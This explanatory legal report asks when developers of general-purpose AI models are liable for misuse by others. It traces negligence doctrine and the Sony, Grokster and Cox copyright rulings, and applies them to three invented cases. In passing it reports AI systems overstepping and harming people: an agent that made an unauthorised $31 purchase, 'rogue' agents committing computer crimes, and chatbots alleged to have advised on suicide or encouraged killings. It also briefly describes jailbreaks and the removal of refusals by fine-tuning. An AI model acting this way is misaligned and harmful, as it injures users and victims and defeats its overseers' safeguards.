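# When developers of general-purpose AI models should be liable for misuse by others

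## The problem and the basic legal ideas

A general-purpose AI model can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drawing pictures, so the company that trains it cannot list its uses in advance. Most people use these models lawfully, but a few use them to defraud, hack, abuse or kill. When should the developer, which did none of these things itself, have to pay the victims?

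The question belongs mostly to tort law, which lets an injured person claim money from whoever wronged them. Each US state and each member state of the European Union has its own tort law, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out, so the answer can vary by jurisdiction. American courts have only begun to hear claims against AI developers. These include lawsuits over shootings, as reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) and Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

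The EU's AI Act, as quoted in *General-purpose AI models* by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into many different downstream products. American scholars more often write of "foundation models". In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan contrasts them with narrow models, which might drive a car or diagnose a disease but cannot do both. The developer of a narrow model can work through the ways people might abuse it within its one domain, whereas a general model can be abused in a vast range of ways. This matters in court because so much of tort law depends on what a defendant could have foreseen.

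### From developer to victim

Up to three parties besides the victim may be involved when someone misuses a model and causes an injury. The developer trains the model, a deployer builds it into a product or service, and the user gives it instructions. The developer is often also the deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The victim may never have dealt with any of them.

Only the user knows for certain what a request is for. A deployer may know something about its customers and the setting. For example, a company that sells a drafting tool to law firms has a fair idea who its users are. What the developer can see depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and people reach it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. The developer can scan those requests for suspicious patterns,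 ask for proof of age or profession before unlocking some capabilities, train the model to refuse, and cut off a user or a deployer. Ramakrishnan calls all these safeguards imperfect, and cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Users get round refusals by "jailbreaking", for example by presenting a harmful request as fiction or as an authorised safety test. Even perfect monitoring would show the developer only text, and a question about weak points in a hospital's network reads much the same whether it comes from the hospital's security staff or from an extortionist.

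An open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and alter, leaves the developer with no such view and no off switch.

### Misuse and other harms

People sue AI companies over several kinds of injury, including those caused by misuse. In a misuse case, a person deliberately uses the model to do something unlawful. But a model can also do damage that nobody asked for. Ramakrishnan's mildest example is OpenAI's Operator agent, which spent $31 of its user's money on eggs with no instruction that justified the purchase. Eight state attorneys general made more serious allegations of this kind in complaints they filed against OpenAI in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes against the user's intention.

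In other suits, the injured person is the user. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes claims by the parents of Adam Raine, 16, and Zane Shamblin, 23. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT advised their son on methods of suicide, and Shamblin's parents allege that it caused their son's mental illness and death.

This report covers only misuse. Rogue agents and injured users also raise hard problems, but those cases don't involve a second wrongdoer who chose to do the harm and is plainly more to blame than the developer, which is what makes misuse awkward for tort law. Some cases are hard to classify. Ayanian also describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a man named Stein-Erik Solberg to kill his mother and then himself. This looks like misuse because a user killed someone else, but the plaintiffs' theory is that the chatbot inspired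 the violence, whereas the typical misuser already has a purpose and wants help. Such a case is relevant to misuse to the extent that the developer cites the killer's own crime as a reason not to be held liable.

### Why victims sue the developer

Liability has two main aims. One is to compensate victims by moving the cost of an injury to someone responsible for it. The other is to deter injuries, since people who expect to pay for them have a reason to prevent them.

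Victims often cannot recover damages from the person who harmed them. An attacker may die in the attack, a hacker may remain unknown, and a fraudster may have spent the money before being caught. Victims of crime have long looked for someone else to sue, and *Negligence Liability for Crimes and Intentional Torts Committed by Others*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, describes a high incidence of litigation against people and institutions whose negligence arguably created the conditions for the harm. An AI developer is a more practical defendant than many wrongdoers because it is easy to find and usually has money.

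A developer is a convenient defendant, but that is a poor reason to hold it liable. If the need for compensation were enough, carmakers would be liable for every hit-and-run. Tort law is also a clumsy way to get money to injured people. The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in 1881 that lawsuits take a great deal of time and money and help only those whose injurer is both a wrongdoer and able to pay, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* recounts. Holmes thought people would do better to carry their own insurance.

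Deterrence is a narrower reason for liability, since it applies only where the developer could have acted differently, such as by closing an account, filtering an output or delaying a release. Liability can also deter too much, because a developer that expects to pay for every misuse has a reason to refuse lawful requests that resemble misuse.

### The legal vocabulary

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who hits a cyclist while reading her phone is negligent. *A Legal Risk Taxonomy for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four elements a claimant must establish: a duty to act with reasonable prudence, a breach of that duty, an actual injury, and a causal link between the breach and the injury. The claimant has to show only that each element is more likely than not, a much lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial. One of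 the paper's examples is a claim that a developer lacked reasonable guardrails to stop its model from giving harmful information to someone who then used that information to hurt others.

The standard of care is objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the leading case, in which a farmer tried to stop his hayrick from catching fire, made things worse, and burned down his neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had done his best but still held him liable. By the same reasoning, a developer's sincere belief that its safeguards were adequate is no defence if a reasonable developer would have done more. Ramakrishnan argues that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

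The first question is duty, meaning whether the defendant had to take care for the claimant's safety at all. A motorist owes care to everyone on the road, but a stranger who walks past a drowning man usually owes him nothing. Two established rules conflict when someone misuses a developer's model. An article in Lawfare states the broader rule, that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and applies it to frontier AI developers. Under the narrower rule, private citizens ordinarily have no duty to protect others from criminal attack. A judgment reprinted in the teaching text *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* justifies this rule by the unfairness of making people answer for "the unanticipated criminal acts of third parties". A developer's duty therefore depends largely on whether a court sees it as having created a danger by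 releasing the model or as a bystander to someone else's crime.

Judges can also rule that classes of ordinary commerce carry no duty. For example, courts have held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences, according to the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law that Ramakrishnan quotes. Some people in the AI industry seem to want a similar exemption for models. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who has argued that only specific applications should give rise to liability, never the base model. Ramakrishnan calls a total exemption indefensible but admits that it is unclear how much liability for misuse ordinary negligence principles support.

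Causation ties the careless act to the injury. If a lifeguard was asleep while a swimmer died of a heart attack, and no rescue could have prevented the death, the lifeguard's carelessness did not cause it. California, where many of the suits against AI companies are under way, has a model jury instruction on causation, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025). Under it, a cause must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, more than remote or trivial, and in most cases conduct does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it. "Conduct" here means the careless act, so the jury considers whether the attack would have happened even if the developer had taken reasonable care, perhaps by suspending the account, rather than whether it would have happened if the chatbot had not existed. The victim's claim may fail if the attacker would have got the same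 help from a rival's chatbot. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the claimant loses.

A criminal's contribution to the harm does not automatically relieve the developer of liability. Under a companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation*, a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person was also a substantial factor in causing the harm.

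A superseding cause ends the earlier actor's responsibility. If a builder carelessly leaves a hammer on the pavement and a passer-by uses it to attack a stranger, a court may well treat the attack as superseding the builder's carelessness. Common-law judges once treated intervening crimes this way almost automatically, but California's courts largely no longer do so. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 433. Affirmative Defense* (2025), the defendant must prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit this type of act. A crime also does not excuse the defendant when the danger of that crime is what made its conduct careless, so a locksmith who fits a broken lock cannot use the burglar's crime as a defense. The case law is not uniform, though, and the notes to the same instruction include a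 1993 decision that criminal conduct will "ordinarily" supersede earlier negligence.

One legal question is how precisely a developer must have foreseen the crime. *Acting with AI* (2026) warns that the probabilistic output of language models makes foreseeability hard to apply. It discusses the legal scholar Anat Lior's reply that courts can consider classes of failure without requiring anyone to have predicted the particular instance. It accepts that this helps to establish a duty, but leaves open how to divide fault among several parties. Lior's approach looks strong for misuse, because leading developers promised the White House in 2023 that they would test their models for it. A company that made this promise can hardly claim that misuse was unexpected, though it can still argue that it had no reason to expect the particular user or method. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) offers a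 partial answer for jailbreaks, proposing that they break the chain of causation only when they are sophisticated. Otherwise, a company could weaken its safeguards and then argue in its defense that users had defeated them.

Under strict liability, people are liable for harm even if they took care to prevent it. For example, someone who keeps a tiger is liable when it bites a visitor, however good the cage. Courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2018) argues that courts should keep the first condition and drop the second. The second would be awkward to apply to AI, because a court would have to decide whether the relevant activity is training the most capable models, which only a handful of firms do, or using them, which millions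 of people do.

The choice between negligence and strict liability affects which activities people undertake, as well as who wins in court. The Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Strict Liability* explains that fault-based liability suits cases where due care is enough to protect others, whereas strict liability also gives people a reason to consider whether an activity is worth doing at all. Applying strict liability to every misuse of a general-purpose model would make developers liable for a very wide range of harms. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal its contents. The developer would be liable for the theft under a general rule of strict liability, a result Ramakrishnan expects virtually all courts to reject.

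Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed. For example, a friend who knowingly drives a burglar to the house may be liable for the burglary. According to Dietrich and Ridge's *Accessories in Private Law*, the liability of an accessory such as this friend requires sufficient involvement in the wrong and a culpable state of mind, generally knowledge of the wrong. That knowledge is hard to prove against a defendant with millions of customers. Vicarious liability, another form, does not require it but usually depends on supervision, as when a delivery company pays for a crash that its driver caused, an example from Nolo's *Vicarious liability*. This is also an obstacle for claimants, because developers do not employ their users. A negligence claim avoids both obstacles because it holds the developer liable for its own carelessness, even though the injury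 came through another person's crime.

### Three test cases

Rules are easier to compare on fixed facts, so the sections that follow apply each one to the same three invented cases.

In the chatbot case, a company runs a general-purpose chatbot on its own servers. Its automated system flags one account for messages about killing people, but nobody closes it. Over the next few weeks, the user asks about crowded places, timing and weapons, and the answers help him plan an attack. He kills several people and dies at the scene. The victims' families sue the company.

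In the image case, a company hosts a general image tool and sells subscriptions to designers, advertisers and hobbyists. Subscribers can switch on a permissive mode that relaxes the filter on nudity, and many use it for lawful art. Others upload photographs of people they know, make sexual images of them without their consent, and post the images under false names. The people in the photographs sue the company.

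In the open-weight case, a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with hacking and then publishes the model's files for anyone to download. A criminal group removes the refusals by training the model further and uses the altered model to break into a hospital's computers and lock its records. The hospital loses money, and a patient whose operation it has to postpone suffers lasting injury. The developer never saw any of the group's requests. Nobody has identified the criminals, and the hospital and the patient sue the developer.

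## The substantial-lawful-use rule, from the video recorder to Cox v. Sony

For more than forty years, American courts have faced a version of this problem in copyright suits by film studios and record companies against suppliers of video recorders, file-sharing programs and internet connections. The courts developed the substantial-lawful-use rule, under which supplying a product with substantial lawful uses does not by itself make the supplier liable for the product's unlawful uses. A general-purpose model has more lawful uses than a video recorder, so the rule would defeat most misuse claims against AI developers if courts extended it to them.

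### The staple article of commerce

The rule comes from patent law. A patent owner can sue anyone who makes, uses or sells the invention without permission. Under the doctrine of contributory infringement, the owner can also sue some people who supply parts. Section 271(c) of the US patent statute, as quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc.* (1984), covers a seller who knows that a component is "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. It does not cover a "staple article or commodity of commerce suitable for substantial noninfringing use". A shop that sells ordinary screws is therefore not liable for contributory infringement, even if a customer uses them to build a patented machine.

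The exception stops patent owners from extending their monopolies to goods they did not invent. If they could sue the shop, they would in effect control the trade in screws. The Court had warned in 1912 that liability for selling anything a buyer could use to infringe "would block the wheels of commerce".

### The video recorder

Sony sold millions of Betamax video recorders. In 1976 Universal and Disney sued the company, arguing that Betamax owners infringed copyright when they taped the studios' programmes and that Sony was liable for it. The studios wanted damages, Sony's profits and an order to stop it making and selling the machine, but asked for nothing from the owners. The trial court ruled for Sony, the appeals court ruled for the studios, and in January 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four.

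Both sides had surveyed several hundred Betamax owners. Most mainly recorded a programme to watch it once at a more convenient time, which the Court called "time-shifting", though a substantial number also kept libraries of tapes. The Court gave two reasons for treating time-shifting as lawful. First, some copyright owners did not mind it. Representatives of professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey testified that they had no objection, and sports made up 7.3% of all Betamax recording. Second, even when a copyright owner objected, private time-shifting was "fair use", an exception to copyright, because the studios had not shown that it was likely to harm them.

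The Copyright Act did not expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, so the Court borrowed the staple-article doctrine from patent law. It held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if people widely use the equipment for legitimate purposes. It then required only that the product be "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". Under this test, a maker does not have to show that most of its customers behave lawfully, or that lawful uses are already common. The Court declined to say how much lawful use would be enough, since time-shifting met the standard however it was interpreted.

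### How much lawful use is enough?

The justices returned to that question in 2005, in a case about Grokster, a program that people used mostly to swap copyrighted music and films. All nine agreed that its distributor could be liable for inducement, or promoting infringement, so they did not need to decide whether the program also failed the *Sony* test. Six of them discussed the point anyway and split three to three.

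In *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd* (2005), Justice Stephen Breyer thought that Grokster passed the substantial-lawful-use test. The film companies' own expert had classed 75% of the files on the network as infringing and another 15% as probably infringing, leaving about 10% apparently lawful. In *Sony* (1984), about 9% of recordings were of programmes whose owners had agreed to home taping. Breyer reasoned that if 9% was substantial, 10% should be too. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg found the evidence insufficient, both on how much lawful sharing was taking place and on whether it was likely to grow.

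Breyer's comparison is generous to Grokster because his 9% leaves out all the time-shifting that the Court had separately found to be fair use. The lawful share of Betamax recording was therefore a good deal higher. His argument from the word "capable" is stronger. He conceded that 10% might well be too little if it were permanent, but thought it enough if lawful use could reasonably be expected to grow. Home-video rental, for example, became an industry although nobody had mentioned it in *Sony*.

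Breyer also wanted inventors to know their legal position before launching a product. On his reading, the law protects them unless customers will use the product "almost exclusively" to infringe, or the inventors actively promote infringement. A stricter test would require business plans, profit forecasts and expert evidence about alternative designs. The parties in *Grokster* already disagreed about whether the program could filter out infringing files. The film companies called this easy, while Grokster and several computer science professors said it was not. Breyer thought one merit of the *Sony* rule was that a judge need not decide who was right. The drawback is that a distributor can leave out a filter that would have worked.

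### Cox v. Sony

In the third big case, Sony was a plaintiff instead of the defendant. Its music business and other music companies sued the internet provider Cox Communications in 2018 over subscribers who shared songs illegally. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), a monitoring company had notified Cox of more than 160,000 instances of illegal sharing that it traced to subscribers' connections. Cox issued warnings and suspended service but terminated only a handful of subscribers, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026).

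In 2019, a Virginia jury found that Cox had wilfully enabled the copying of more than 10,000 works and awarded $1 billion, or almost $100,000 per work. An appeals court threw out the award before the Supreme Court took the case (Stohr, 2026, *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*). Vicarious liability in copyright requires that the defendant profit directly from the infringement and have the right and ability to supervise it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the appeals court rejected the vicarious claim because Cox charged a flat monthly fee whatever its subscribers did online. It upheld the contributory claim because Cox had kept supplying internet access to people it knew would use it to infringe.

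On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the finding of contributory infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a company is not liable for "merely providing a service to the general public" while knowing that some customers will infringe. The plaintiff has to prove that the company intended infringement, and can do so in only two ways. The first is to show that the company induced infringement, meaning that it "actively encourages infringement through specific acts" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*). The second is to show that the service is "tailored to" infringement, meaning that it is not capable of substantial or commercially significant lawful uses. Cox had done nothing to promote piracy, and internet access obviously has lawful uses. Thomas added that Congress ordinarily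 says so when it wants to impose secondary liability, so judges should be slow to extend it.

*Cox* changed the role of the *Sony* test. In 1984, lawful uses protected Sony from a claim based on its sale of video recorders. Now a company whose service has lawful uses is protected from every contributory claim except inducement, even if it knows which customers are infringing.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the rule. She would have let courts infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge, as in the ordinary tort of aiding and abetting. According to the law firm Procopio, she found the notices to Cox too vague for this because they identified internet connections, not the people using them.

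Sotomayor's other objection concerned the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which gives online companies a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability if they meet certain conditions. They must have a policy of cutting off repeat infringers, and many services must also take down infringing material after a notice. Cox had lost this protection because its policy was inadequate, but under the majority's rule it didn't need the protection. Sotomayor wrote that internet providers "no longer face any realistic probability of secondary liability", which would leave them little reason to keep acting on notices. Cox's lawyer made a concession on this point at oral argument, according to the law firm MSK. The majority replied that the safe harbours are only defences and do not create liability. That may be the right reading of the statute, but it does not address her point about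 incentives.

The law professors Cotropia and Gibson (2026) call the result "a welcome corrective" in *Getting Online Copyright Right*. Bloomberg Government's *High Court Should've Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* is less favorable, and warns that the rule is simple to state but may be complicated to apply.

### Copyright claims against AI developers

Several copyright owners had sued AI developers partly over what users did with chatbots, relying mostly on the claim that the developers knew about the infringement. Concord Music Group and other publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of Claude, over song lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed their secondary claims in March 2025 because an allegation that unidentified users might ask for lyrics did not establish that anyone had infringed. She let an amended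 version go ahead that October. Law360's *Music Publishers Can Pursue Copyright Suit Against Anthropic* (2025) reports that the publishers had by then plausibly alleged that Anthropic knew people were using Claude to create lyrics.

*Cox* made that allegation insufficient. Less than a month after the decision, the publishers tried to drop their contributory and vicarious claims for good in Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026). Anthropic did not agree at first and asked the judge to rule in its favour instead. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (2026) then required either that the parties agree on a withdrawal or that the publishers seek leave to amend their complaint, because a plaintiff cannot drop individual claims by filing a notice.

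The New York Times also gave up its contributory claim against OpenAI after OpenAI asked Judge Sidney Stein to reconsider it in light of *Cox*, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026). Stein had let the claim proceed in April 2025, citing numerous examples of allegedly infringing outputs and "widely publicized" infringement by users, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) describes. The newspaper tried to replace the claim with one against Microsoft, arguing that Microsoft had built a computing platform exclusively for OpenAI, designed to train its models. Stein refused because the newspaper had not shown good cause for adding the new theory. His order, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement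 claim* (2026), dismisses with prejudice, meaning permanently, the claims that OpenAI and Microsoft materially contributed to infringement by end users. The publisher Ziff Davis lost its active claim on the same terms but may still bring claims about several newer models, including GPT-5.

Developers can infer only a little from these dismissals, because the plaintiffs backed down and neither judge had to explain in these orders how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. But the plaintiffs' experienced copyright lawyers evidently thought they would lose.

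One claim against an AI company has survived in *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, where a group of authors is suing over a toolkit that NVIDIA's customers use to build language models. NVIDIA compared the toolkit to Cox's internet service, since both have many lawful uses. But the authors' claim targeted only a set of scripts that allegedly helped customers download and prepare a dataset containing pirated books. Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026) reports that the judge agreed to look at the scripts, which the authors say serve only to speed up infringement. The judge has ruled only on allegations, and NVIDIA may yet disprove them.

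A photographer's suit against Twitter, now X, also survived. He had sent more than 100 takedown notices, and Twitter allegedly ignored them all. The judge distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Cox had at least tried to discourage infringement. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit takes this to mean that *Cox* does not protect wilful blindness. That is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's ruling, since ignoring a notice neither encourages infringement nor removes a service's lawful uses. Zvi Rosen, a law professor who supported Sony in *Cox*, told MLex that contributory claims are now weaker but not dead.

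### The whole model or one feature?

A general-purpose model will always pass the test if a court judges it as a whole. People use it to draft letters, fix software and study for exams, and no plausible amount of fraud or hacking would make those uses insubstantial. Breyer and Ginsburg would have agreed on this. The test therefore cannot distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. A company that removed every safeguard from its chatbot would still pass if it did not promote misuse, because the chatbot's lawful uses would remain.

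Whether a product has substantial lawful uses can depend on whether the court considers the whole product or only one part, such as a separate mode with weaker filters or a fine-tuned version (a model trained further on chosen examples). Suppose a company fine-tunes its image model to remove clothing from photographs and sells the result as an add-on. The add-on is one of thousands of uses of the company's image service, but it may have almost no lawful use on its own.

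*Nazemian* supports judging the add-on separately, and so does the patent statute that the rule came from. Section 271(c) covers the sale of a "component", so a seller would be unlikely to avoid liability by packaging a specially made part with ordinary screws. In *Sony*, the Supreme Court judged the Betamax as a whole, even though it had a pause button for skipping advertisements while recording. Judging the button separately would not have changed the outcome, because it also had lawful uses.

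A plaintiff could make any product fail the test by defining the feature at issue narrowly enough. The narrowest possible "feature" of a chatbot is its capacity to give the very answer that helped a criminal, and that feature has no lawful use by definition. Courts would need a limit, and a sensible one is to judge separately only what the developer made separately, such as a mode that users switch on, a script that they download or a model that the developer fine-tuned and released under its own name. A capacity that emerged from general training along with thousands of others would not count as a separate product. Developers could still avoid scrutiny by building a dangerous feature into the main model, so this limit would only partly solve the problem.

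### A sold machine and a monitored service

Sony could do nothing about a Betamax after it left the shop. The Court stressed that Sony's only contact with users came "at the moment of sale", and contrasted this with older cases in which the defendant had a continuing relationship with the infringer. Courts had held dance halls liable for the music their bands played without permission. They had also held a chain of stores liable for bootleg records sold by a business that ran its record departments. The chain could police that business, so holding it liable put responsibility "where it can and should be effectively exercised".

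The developer of a hosted model can scan requests and close accounts, which makes it much more like the chain of stores than like Sony. Sony was protected partly because it had no such control, so it seems odd to give this developer the same protection only because its model has lawful uses.

In *Cox*, the Supreme Court protected an internet provider even though it also had a continuing relationship with its customers and could cut them off. That probably settles the issue in copyright law, but it is a weaker argument for protecting AI developers in other areas of law. Cox was told which connections were used to infringe, but several people in a home may share a connection, and cutting it off takes the internet away from all of them. An AI developer can often read what a particular account asked for and what the model replied, and a suspended user loses only a chatbot. Under Sotomayor's narrower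 view of the law, Cox was still not liable, but a developer with a detailed warning about one account might be.

Under a different rule in trademark law, a manufacturer can be liable if it keeps supplying a product to a particular merchant it knows is mislabelling it. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in a footnote to *Sony* that Sony would easily pass this test, since it did not supply "identified individuals known by it" to be infringing. A developer that hosts its model could fail the test if it kept serving a user after its staff confirmed the misuse, but it could still serve everyone else. The trademark rule therefore keeps most of the protection for lawful commerce without excusing a supplier that knowingly serves a wrongdoer.

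### From copyright to bodily injury

Tort law does not require a judge in a shooting case to follow *Sony* or *Cox*. Both interpret a federal copyright statute, whereas judges made most of the law of negligence. A developer would have to persuade a court to adopt the rule, and several of the reasons for it do not apply to negligence.

The Court's fear of monopoly doesn't apply to injury claims. A win for the studios in 1984 would have given them control over the sale of video recorders, a result the Court thought extraordinary. A bereaved family that wins damages from an AI company gains no such control over chatbots. The family's loss also differs in kind from the record companies' loss. Breyer was unsure whether file sharing had reduced the amount of music being made, and he pointed out that record companies had other remedies, including thousands of suits against individual users, digital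 watermarks and cheap lawful downloads. None of these would help a family whose relative was killed by someone who is also dead.

Copyright law is also unusual in letting an owner claim between $750 and $30,000 per infringed work without proving any financial loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A service with millions of users could therefore owe ruinous damages for small individual harms, which gave Breyer a reason to insist on a clear rule. Injured people, by contrast, have to prove their losses, although the total after a mass-casualty attack could also be enormous.

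Breyer's doubts about judges also apply to AI. A negligence trial against an AI developer will involve a dispute about whether a better filter was feasible, and judges are no better placed to settle that than they were in *Grokster*. Lawful users also have at least as much to lose from an over-cautious chatbot as from a missing video recorder. These are good arguments for limiting liability, but they are less convincing as arguments for ignoring safeguards altogether, because courts regularly decide technical disputes about the safety of cars and medicines.

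A simpler objection to borrowing the rule is that the *Sony* test limits secondary liability, whereas a negligence claim concerns the developer's own alleged carelessness. A product's lawful uses are a good reason to let a company sell it, but they are weak evidence of whether the company took reasonable care in doing so. Car manufacturers, for example, have to fit working brakes even though the uses of cars are overwhelmingly lawful.

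### Laws against tools "primarily designed" for a wrong

Legislators have sometimes chosen a stricter test than *Sony*. Section 1201 of the DMCA bans a tool if it is "primarily designed or produced" to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, if it has only limited commercially significant use apart from breaking them, or if its seller markets it for that purpose. As Breyer read *Sony*, a tool with 10% lawful use might be safe, but under section 1201 that 10% might well count as "limited".

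Newer laws and bills apply similar wording to AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 makes a supplier liable if the "primary purpose or function" of its tool is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. The NO FAKES bill in the US Congress would cover products and services primarily designed to make unauthorised digital replicas of particular people. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, targets people who possess or supply image generators made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images.

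None of these would normally apply to the developer of a general-purpose model, because imitating a singer or producing illegal images is not what the model is mainly for. They are stricter than *Sony* on narrow tools. An app that most people use to clone voices without consent could fail a "primary function" test even if a third of its users were actors cloning their own. The British wording also covers adaptation, so someone who fine-tunes a lawful model for abuse can be liable without the original developer being liable.

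The word "designed" is hard to apply to machine learning, because a general model learns to imitate faces from broad training data, along with everything else, rather than from code written for that purpose. Fine-tuning leaves better evidence of design, because someone had to choose the examples. A training set made up of one singer's recordings is hard to explain innocently if the singer never agreed. Section 1201 also offers a useful way to handle bundling. It applies to a "component, or part thereof", so a seller cannot avoid liability for a lock-breaking tool by packaging it with a media player.

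### The rule in the three test cases

In the chatbot case, a court that borrowed the rule from *Cox* would dismiss the families' claim, because the chatbot has many lawful uses and the company never encouraged an attack. The warning on the killer's account would at most show knowledge, which is not enough under *Cox*. Under the trademark rule, the families would have an argument, because the company kept serving an identifiable account after its system had flagged it. They would still have to show that an automated flag amounts to knowledge, which is difficult when the system flags thousands of harmless accounts.

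The image case depends on whether the court judges the whole tool, its permissive mode, or only the use of that mode on uploaded photographs of real people. The whole tool easily passes the substantial-lawful-use test. The permissive mode probably passes too, since many subscribers use it for lawful art. Under *Sony* it would not matter if abusers outnumbered them, though it might under a "primary function" test. The people in the photographs would do better to focus on the mode's use on photographs of real people. Some of that use is lawful, as when an artist works with a consenting model, but the share could be small. Whether a court should judge that use alone depends on how the company built the product. The company has less reason to object if it made photo editing a distinct part of the permissive mode.

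The original *Sony* reasoning fits the open-weight case best. The developer published a model with many lawful uses and had no contact with the criminals afterwards, much as Sony had no contact with the owners of its video recorders. The altered model might fail even the *Sony* test if its only use were breaking into computers, though security staff use such models to test their own systems. Either way, the criminals made the alterations, and the developer never distributed the altered version. The hospital and the patient would lose under every version of the rule discussed here, whatever precautions the developer took before publishing the model.

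## Inducement: liability for encouraging misuse

A supplier can lose the protection of the substantial-lawful-use rule by promoting unlawful uses. The leading case is *Grokster* (2005), which concerned two companies, Grokster and StreamCast, that gave away file-sharing software. Justice David Souter wrote for the Supreme Court that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringement that results. The plaintiff has to prove that object by "clear expression or other affirmative steps".

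Souter took the idea of inducement from older case law. In 1911 the Court held a film company liable for unauthorised screenings of *Ben-Hur* because it "not only expected but invoked" them in its advertising, and said the principle was "recognized in every part of the law". Inducement is therefore easier to extend to fraud, hacking or violence than the *Sony* rule, which the Court borrowed from patent law.

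Knowing that customers infringe is not inducement. Ordinary business such as technical support or product updates isn't either, according to a summary of the decision hosted by SCOTUSblog (2009). But a company that does promote infringement can be liable even for infringement by users who never saw its advertisements, because Souter treated distributing the product as part of the wrong.

### The evidence against Grokster and StreamCast

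Neither company ran a central server, so neither could see which files its users copied. Both knew that people mainly used the software to infringe, and the film companies had told them about 8 million copyrighted files on their networks. Souter looked for evidence that the companies wanted users to infringe, and he stressed three kinds.

The most damaging evidence concerned efforts by Grokster and StreamCast to attract users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service that record companies had sued. A StreamCast executive wrote that if a court shut Napster down, StreamCast would be ready "to capture the flood of their 32 million users". Grokster put codes in its website so that people searching for Napster would find Grokster instead. Napster's users had overwhelmingly swapped copyrighted files, and Souter inferred that a company trying to attract them wanted infringement. In a draft advertisement,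 StreamCast also asked where users went "when the lights went off at Napster". The record did not show whether StreamCast ever ran the advertisement, but Souter still counted it as evidence of the company's purpose.

Neither Grokster nor StreamCast had tried to build a filter. Grokster e-mailed warnings to some users but never blocked anyone. StreamCast turned down another firm's offer to help monitor infringement, and it blocked the internet addresses of organisations it suspected of monitoring its network. Souter thought the missing filters were evidence of intent, although the appeals court had thought them irrelevant because the companies had no duty to police their users.

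Finally, both companies made their money from advertising, so they earned more as people used the software more, and people used it mostly to infringe. Souter accepted that this would prove nothing by itself, since many honest businesses also earn more from heavier use.

Under a footnote in *Grokster*, a court cannot hold a company liable merely for failing to take steps against infringement, such as filtering, if its product has substantial lawful uses and there is no other evidence of intent. Otherwise, a plaintiff could avoid *Sony* by pointing to a safeguard the company had left out.

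The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts without finding either company liable. Grokster settled and shut down later that year, and the trial judge held StreamCast liable in 2006.

### Lime Wire and isoHunt

Later courts found inducement on similar evidence. In 2010 a federal judge in New York held Lime Wire, another file-sharing company, liable. Lime Wire had a filter, but users had to turn it on, and the judge did not accept this as a meaningful effort to reduce infringement. A safeguard that works only if the misuser turns it on is therefore unlikely to help a developer's defense much.

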